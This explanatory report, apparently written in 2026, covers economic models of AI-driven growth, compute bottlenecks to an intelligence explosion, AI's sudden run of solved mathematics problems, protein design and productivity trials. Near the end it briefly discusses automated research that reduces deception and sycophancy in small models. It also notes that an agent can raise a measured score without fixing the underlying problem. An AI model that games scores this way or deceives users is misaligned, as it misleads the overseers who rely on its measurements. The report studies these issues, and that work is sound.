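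| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all paid work (a third of GDP) | Tasks worth 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Free software brings a small gain at every elasticity in the table, but the gain from automating nearly everything ranges from roughly a doubling to several thousand-fold. The software example is therefore not enough to determine what would happen if AI took over most human work.

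Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ, based on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. These estimates average 0.3 in a review by Gechert and colleagues (2022) and are 0.4 to 0.5 in a newer study by Young (2025). They are upper limits for σ, because firms can also replace workers by automating further tasks. Information technology's small share of American business income also suggests that σ is low. That share peaked at about 4.3% and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. This is good evidence about computers that people direct, but weaker evidence about AI systems that could do the remaining tasks themselves.

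### What automation contributed to past growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this task-based approach to AI. They showed that bottlenecks could hold growth down while automation continued, but that growth could explode if AI took over all production of both goods and ideas. Their model assumed that neither people nor machines got better at a given task. Jones and Tonetti let both improve, and used American data to estimate how fast each had done so.

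A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. If machines improve gradually, the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti therefore split growth into two parts:

growth of total factor productivity = baseline + capital's share of income × (productivity growth of machines − productivity growth of workers)

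Both growth rates inside the brackets refer to performance at individual tasks. The baseline includes workers getting better at the tasks they still do and everything else, such as better products.

Between 1950 and 2023, a measure of labour's productivity in private business rose by 2.3% a year. But automation also raises this measure by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, even if they get no better at them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, that automation accounts for 1.7 / 0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points of growth a year, which leaves nothing to attribute to workers getting better at their tasks. Better machines must then explain nearly all the growth in total factor productivity, and they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than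 workers. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than in 1950.

| Sector | Growth of total factor productivity per year | Share of remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over workers (points per year, at least) | Growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
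| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column shows what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in the starting year. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did. But those tasks would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs, and further improvement would hardly have mattered. Private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. Individual industries would have lost less, partly because the starting year for most is 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up.

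These results depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines do well at many tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at many that people find easy, such as walking. When every task is essential, firms have to assign more workers to the tasks people do badly, so the tasks that suit machines best tend to use the most labour. If firms instead automated tasks that needed few workers, automation would explain less of past growth and the machines' lead would shrink.

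A bigger problem is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector, then to estimate how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. The finding that machines improved much faster than people is believable on other grounds, but the size of the lead and the 87% figure are provisional.

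### Growth over the next few decades

To project the effects of AI, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and firms use the better machines to automate more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. They assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up both. In the model, ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated for the whole American economy.

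They simulate two scenarios. In one, AI continues the past pattern, and machines improve at the rate measured for private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls the second scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026, which show slightly faster growth than the March version of the paper.

If AI continues the past pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2.0% to 2.3% by 2040, 2.6% by 2060 and 3.0% by 2080. Incomes in 2060 are 15% higher than they would have been with steady growth. In the Moore's Law Everywhere scenario, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when incomes are 3.2 times their old trend level. In the March version, incomes in this scenario become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

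The fast scenario begins with growth of 4.7% in 2020, more than double the actual trend, so it is more useful for estimating the delay before an explosion than for predicting dates. Even if machines everywhere suddenly began to improve like computers, the explosion would take several decades.

Other economists forecast smaller gains over the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points.

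Long-run growth in the model depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers are assumed to improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. Yet in the slower scenario, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so data on past automation can't show which path the economy is on.

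At full automation, output depends only on the amount of capital and how productive it is. In the model, people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, the capital stock grows by 0.2 × 40% − 5% = 3% a year. If better machines double output per dollar of capital, the stock grows by 11% a year, and after another doubling, by 27%. More output also pays for more research, which improves the machines further. No step in this loop requires human labor, and all income goes to the owners of capital. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a talk on an earlier version, reports that full automation would lead to infinite income in about two centuries.

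Jones and Tonetti also consider a middle case, in which the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the January 2026 version of their results, which set the elasticity σ at 0.5, incomes in this case became infinite after 178 years. In the May version, which sets σ at 0.3, growth instead settles at 19% a year. But in both versions, output in 2040 is only 4% above trend. The elasticity therefore affects the forecast for the next few decades much less than the forecast for the distant future.

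### Whether the model assumes slow automation

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model contains hardly anything specific to AI, and that economists would have recognised its main parts ten years earlier. He thinks it describes past automation reasonably well, but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect rapid growth. Its parameters come from decades in which machines could do only narrow tasks, and AI may change those parameters.

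He is largely right about the dates. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If automation reduces that share by 1.7% a year, it will take about 41 years to halve. The feedback loop shortens this only gradually, so the slow scenario mostly extends the old rate of automation. If AI automated half of the remaining tasks within ten years, the rate would be about 7% a year, faster than in any sector in the table above. Moore's Law Everywhere partly answers the criticism, because it assumes much faster automation and growth still takes decades to explode, so the weak links cause some of the delay by themselves.

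Coey also points out that each new idea in the model improves machines by the same factor at every task. In practice, companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. But companies have had this incentive since 1950, so the measured rate of automation already includes their efforts. The objection holds only if AI makes it easier than before to direct research at a bottleneck. Coey thinks it might, by helping scientists search earlier work and choose between hypotheses.

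His other suggestion is to add "digital workers" that companies can build as fast as they can pay for them. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they have mastered, so digital workers would change little in that respect. The more important difference is that AI may be general. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines master one task after another along a curve fitted to the period from 1950 to 2023. Improving a specialised machine such as a combine harvester does not help automate accounting, but a system that can learn many kinds of work might master a large share of the remaining tasks at about the same time.

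Coey would also like AI research to be modelled separately from other research. The network model by Davidson and colleagues does this, and its simulation reached a singularity within six years. Both models belong to the same economic tradition, so the gap between six years and several decades comes largely from their assumptions about how fast automation spreads and which research it speeds up.

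The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it predicts robots will match typical workers at general labour by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog expects machines to outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It argues that the elasticity would then stop mattering, because people would no longer be the weak links.

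Full automation would remove people as a constraint, but the elasticity would still matter, because the slowest machines would hold back the rest. The model doesn't show this because it assumes that machines improve at the same rate at every task. Suppose robot hands became 5% more productive each year and computer chips 40%. If every task were essential, the productivity of the whole system would eventually rise at little more than 5% a year. Growth could still accelerate as the robots built more robots, but far more slowly than if everything improved as fast as the chips. The model also omits land and natural resources, which Conversable Economist notes AI can't create. The blog itself predicts that limits such as energy will remain after 2030.

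The prediction about robots has less support than the one about software. The blog bases it partly on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Laboratory robots would also have to become cheap and reliable before they removed many weak links.

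### Computing power as a bottleneck in AI research

The same logic applies inside an AI company. AI systems can do more and more of the thinking that research requires, but the company also needs computing power to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the weak-link formula to combine thinking and computing power, then put the result into the equation for the growth of ideas. They ask what happens if AI takes over research while the number of chips stays fixed.

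If σ is above 1, extra thinking can replace experiments, and progress accelerates whenever λ, the gain from more researchers, exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter because only part of the research effort grows. If thinking makes up a third of research effort, for example, λ must be more than three times β. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

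In the model, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The estimate of σ is based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to pay. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that thinking can easily replace computing power.

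But some experiments may need to be nearly as large as the leading models, and those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could afford, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that better thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

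Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. As a result, the number of large experiments each company could run never changed in their data, which makes it very hard to learn how companies trade off experiments against staff. The higher estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

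Researchers could loosen this limit by learning more from small experiments. If they can predict the behaviour of a leading model from runs a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. Greenblatt relied on a similar possibility when he defended his estimate of a large speedup. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs.

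*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

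The paper also discusses evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new methods need huge training runs, automated researchers might discover them long before anyone has enough chips to benefit. But the pattern may partly exist because companies expected to have more computing power each year and so had little reason to search for methods that work well on small systems.

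Weak links can also occur within the software. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law implies that training can never become more than twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model development that are easiest to check, and then progress slows again.

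Human judgement may be another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement in AI. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of a system, but extra copies can't help with research tasks that only people can do. Greater capability reduces the number of such tasks. If research sped up because more copies were running, the acceleration would therefore stall unless the systems also learned to do the remaining human tasks. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, so an intelligence explosion might not occur even if the model's conditions for one were met.

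*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough estimate of how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It calculates that each extra point would have to make research 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025, so the increase would be 9% per point, and the staff probably overestimated it. However, the benefit of each extra point seems to be rising, so it could still reach 15%.

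### How fast organisations change

Weak links can include organisational and political change as well as tasks that machines can't do. Conversable Economist lists such change among the things that could hold growth back. The best-known version of this argument is in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organisations need time to find uses for it, adopt it safely and reorganise their work.

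Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a weak link disappears once machines can do the task more cheaply than people. But a hospital may keep requiring a doctor's signature long after a machine makes better diagnoses, because the law, insurers or patients demand it. Better AI might help people reform such rules, but it wouldn't automatically remove them.

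Some evidence suggests a long delay. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Many were probably judging weaker systems than those available by the end of 2026, and firms are not always good at predicting how they will use a new technology. The survey is therefore better evidence that adoption starts slowly than that the eventual effects will be small. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

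AI companies face fewer of these delays in their own research, because their staff can use a new model almost immediately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The argument about slow organisations is therefore much stronger for world output than for AI research.

Politics can slow the research that AI systems do by limiting its supply of computing power. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI systems can't replace large experiments with better thinking, such cancellations would slow their research no matter how capable the systems became.

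## Mathematics since AI began solving its open problems

Pure mathematics has few of the weak links that slow other research. Mathematicians need almost no equipment, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The field's recent history is therefore close to a natural experiment on the effects of better research tools and of automated researchers, though it lacks a comparison group. Between 1992 and 2025 mathematicians gained the web, online papers and much faster computers, but people still had to find most of the proofs. In 2026 AI systems began to find proofs of famous conjectures.

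### Thirty-two problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post from early December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

At that pace, AI and mathematicians together would solve 64 problems in a year, 16 times the record. Fewer than 32 problems were solved in the 34 years to 2025, or less than one a year, so the recent pace is at least 68 times the earlier average. Both ratios assume that the half-year was typical of a full year. Without that assumption, AI and mathematicians still solved eight times as many problems in half a year as were solved in the best earlier year.

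The ratios give every problem the same weight, so the Riemann hypothesis counts no more than the problem ranked 100th. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem rather than how hard it is, and they probably favour old and easily stated problems. Nobody knows how many hours people spent on these problems before 2026 or how much computing went into them afterwards, so the ratios can't show whether research productivity rose. They also omit the mathematical work of finding new concepts and asking good questions.

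Another ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), gives a similar impression. To produce it, language models compared pairs of problems by importance, and a statistical model turned their judgements into a list. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that these problems included 90 of the 500 on the list, or 18%. Some of the 90 may be partial results, because OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved only in special cases. Three of the proofs were withdrawn within days and 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

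Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was also about a fifth in OpenAI's October release. The number of AI results would be less impressive if most were counterexamples, because a single counterexample refutes a conjecture and a computer can sometimes find one by brute search.

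### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered it on 8 September, showing that such a flow can blow up.

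According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, used an unreleased model to find the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), says it started on 1 September, with agents working on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. By its account, they solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents began, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

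If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes throughout, they spent 880,000 agent-hours on it. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that long. But an agent-hour isn't equivalent to a human hour, and a conversion based on words gives a much larger figure. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or nearly 100 billion words. Someone speaking 150 words a minute would need about 11 million hours to say that much, which is over 5,000 working years.

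We can't tell from either figure how long human mathematicians would have taken. Agents that run on the same model are likely to repeat one another's ideas and mistakes, and most of what they wrote probably led nowhere. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words. The safest comparison is in calendar time. The agents took less than four days to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

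Even that comparison depends on how much of the work people had already done. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, with extensive help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, and that the two proofs differ significantly. The company said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

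Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour may have helped. Willison suggests that knowing a solution exists could be enough to persuade a company to spend millions of dollars looking for one. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million. The agents could also draw on decades of published research about fluids. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came first.

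Some cases are even harder to classify. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems for testing AI, declined to credit AI with one solution because the human authors said they could not clearly separate their reasoning from the AI's. The Navier–Stokes agents were more independent, but people chose the problem. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can find proofs, but little evidence about whether it can decide what is worth proving.

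### What a forecaster could have known

Past rates would not have predicted any of this. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the start of 2026, and that two more were solved that year with the help of AI. If solutions arrived at random at an average of one every 26 years, the chance of two or more in one year would be about 1 in 1,400. For the 100 most-discussed problems, the average rate since 1992 implied less than half a solution in six months, and even the rate in the record year implied only two.

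A forecaster could have picked a different reference class, such as the performance of AI on mathematics tests. Five years earlier, AI systems struggled with word problems for schoolchildren. By the summer of 2025 they were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary school students. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected AI to solve research problems eventually. The outside view led to opposite forecasts depending on whether the forecaster used the history of mathematics or the history of AI, which is the weakness Yudkowsky had complained about.

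But people who followed AI closely did not foresee the speed of the change either. In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, an expert expected only that some mildly interesting conjectures might be settled within a year. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered one of OpenAI's October results "complete science fiction". Two weeks before that release, Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that no one could predict where mathematicians would be even three months later.

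The case strongly supports Yudkowsky's weak conclusion, that the modest effect of earlier tools is poor evidence about automated researchers. Computers became much faster between 1992 and 2025, yet mathematicians still solved fewer than one famous problem a year. The rate jumped once AI systems could search for the proofs. Yudkowsky had identified mathematics as a field limited mainly by thinking, but he didn't say when the jump would come, and his argument doesn't predict what happens after it.

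### Whether the faster pace will last

AI may have solved the open problems that were already within its reach, in which case the pace of solutions will soon fall. It may instead have caused a lasting increase in the rate at which mathematicians and machines solve problems. Or the number of solutions may have risen because AI companies directed so much attention at famous problems.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart with a fixed list, because it runs out of problems. The table shows how many of the top 100 problems would be solved in each half-year under different assumptions, starting with the 32 already solved.

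| Half-year | Nothing more within reach | Same share of what remains | Same number each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Second | 0 | 22 | 32 |
| Third | 0 | 15 | 32 |
| Fourth | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Unsolved after two years | 68 | 21 | 0 |

If AI keeps solving 32% of the remaining problems, the number it solves will drop by about a third each time, even if it gets no worse at mathematics. AI might have to improve to keep solving the same share, since the remaining problems are probably harder. So a lower count in 2027 would not prove that AI had solved only the easy problems.

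A better test is to give each new model the problems that earlier ones failed to solve. OpenAI obtained its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, which leaves more than 3,600 to try again. If the next model solves hardly any of them, that would suggest the first results were a one-time gain. If it solves another 9%, the range of problems that AI can solve is still growing.

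Progress on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 suggests that the limit did move. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and under the hypothesis, they all lie on the line where it is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing region at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model then proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. On 20 November, 45 days after OpenAI's release, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

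These results came from different companies, so Anthropic's model may have been capable of the full proof in October. OpenAI also says that its standard procedure, which used about three hours of computing per result, did not produce its zeta result. The results within reach therefore depend on the amount of computing used as well as the model.

New results can also bring other problems within reach. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta result. The release also includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two more new results from the release. Mathematics has always accumulated in this way, but results used to take months or years to spread through journals and seminars.

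There is also some evidence that AI is harvesting existing techniques. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that his favourite trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it, along with two papers based on it, to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". A mathematician usually has only a few such tricks, while a model can draw on nearly everything in print. If most of the 2026 results came from matching old tricks to old problems, good matches will eventually run low, and progress will again depend on how fast people or AI systems invent new tricks. Sauer nevertheless called the solutions "deeply creative", and the zeta paper introduces a new tool, so AI may be able to invent new tricks too.

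Attention explains less, because the most-discussed problems in mathematics already had plenty of it, and the Millennium Prize problems also had a million-dollar prize for each. More attention can still raise the count of solved problems, as it did on the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the problems of Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, as the site's audience grew. Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had noticed.

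The October results did not need extraordinary spending either. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each one used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem solved. Many universities could afford that, so a return to normal levels of interest would not by itself end the faster pace.

A lasting increase in proofs might not bring a lasting increase in mathematical understanding. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better than people at mathematics. He presents this as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction. The amount of material is already some reason for concern, since the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. If people have to understand a result before anyone can build on it, their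 reading speed limits progress. That limit would disappear if AI systems could use results that no person had understood.

The same limit affects practical benefits. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was not aware of any direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. He expects that mathematicians who understood all 372 could use the ideas in many new ways, some of them valuable. So far, though, discovery has become many times faster with no visible effect on productivity.

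### P versus NP

Some of the most experienced people in the field disagree about what AI can solve next. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A completed sudoku is quick to check, for example, but no known method can fill in very large ones quickly. Nearly all experts believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check (P ≠ NP), but nobody had proved it by early December 2026.

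On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a related conjecture about how hard it is to calculate certain algebraic expressions. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that computer scientists had treated the conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, responded in a blog post that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

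Aaronson gives more weight to the recent run of results, and Fortnow to the lack of a promising method. Fortnow's doubt is based on more than decades of failure, because computer scientists have proved that several of their standard techniques cannot settle P versus NP. A proof would probably need a new kind of idea. If AI has mainly been combining existing techniques, P versus NP should take much longer to solve than the other famous problems did. A proof within the next year or two would be strong evidence that AI can do more than combine existing techniques. Continued failure would be harder to interpret, since even a very capable researcher can fail to solve a problem.

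### Proteins that have to be made

Protein design is one of the laboratory sciences best suited to AI. Researchers can describe a protein as a string of letters, they have large databases to learn from, and AlphaFold has made predicting shapes routine. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins through reasoning and code. The models aimed to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, as many drugs must. Proteins based on their designs showed evidence of binding across all five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

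This success rate happens to be close to the 9% of problems that OpenAI's model solved in October, but failures cost far more in the laboratory. A computer can reject a faulty Lean proof almost for free, and an agent can try again at once. A laboratory has to make and test each protein to find out whether it binds. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a laboratory has to test 20 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

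Each round also takes time. If a laboratory needed two weeks to make and test a batch of proteins, it could complete 26 rounds in a year, but it would not finish one in the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on Navier–Stokes. A model with a higher success rate would need fewer rounds, but each would still take two weeks.

A correct proof settles its problem, while a protein that binds to its target is only a candidate drug that still needs years of animal and human testing. The speedup in mathematics therefore carries over best to the parts of other sciences where a computer can check the answer, such as designing an algorithm. In biology, the 2026 evidence shows that AI can supply good candidates quickly, but not that it can shorten most of the work that follows.

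## Experiments and records from AI development

AI development falls between mathematics and protein design in how much time and equipment its tests need. An agent can test a piece of code in seconds, but may need thousands of chips and several weeks to find out whether a new training method works. If automated researchers can speed up their own improvement, the effect should appear in AI development before it does in medicine or world output. Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of AI, but there are few of them and they soon go out of date. Company records are more current, but computing power, staff and research methods all changed together over the period they cover, which makes the effect of AI harder to separate out.

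### Trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran the best-known controlled experiment on how AI affects programmers' productivity (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with models that Anthropic had released in 2024 and early 2025.

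Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and the programmers knew their projects so well that AI could add little. Their mistaken belief about their speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence about AI research consists of researchers' estimates of their own productivity, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026.

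METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were also compatible with a small slowdown. The randomised trial needed people willing to work without AI, but by then many programmers refused to do so or held back the tasks where they most wanted to use it. The trial therefore probably missed the largest gains, and METR decided to change its methods.

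For one of METR's short research *Notes*, Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent, which could at best give an upper limit on the time saved. Another note warns against relying on automatic tests, because project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems.

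### Measurable targets and research judgement

The programmers in these trials used AI as a research tool. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that were closer to automated researchers. The agents, at Anthropic, looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

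Each of the ten failures had a measurement, so an agent could try a method, look at the score and try again, much as an agent in mathematics can submit one proof after another to Lean. This suits AI well because AI can make a great many attempts. It is also somewhat risky, because a method can improve a score without fixing the problem the score is meant to detect.

Somebody still had to decide that these ten failures were worth reducing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgement by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

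With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. The original 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% could be bad luck. But the rerun gives no sign that research judgement improved between August and November, when AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The difference matters most when experiments are slow. Suppose a laboratory picks one of eight proposals through a knockout tournament, with three rounds of pairwise comparisons. If each comparison is right 77% of the time, the best proposal wins the tournament 46% of the time. That falls to 22% if the comparisons are 60% accurate, and to 12.5% if they are coin tosses. The laboratory has to choose in this way when each trial is a three-month training run, but if a trial takes an hour and produces a reliable score, an agent can try all eight proposals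 and keep the best.

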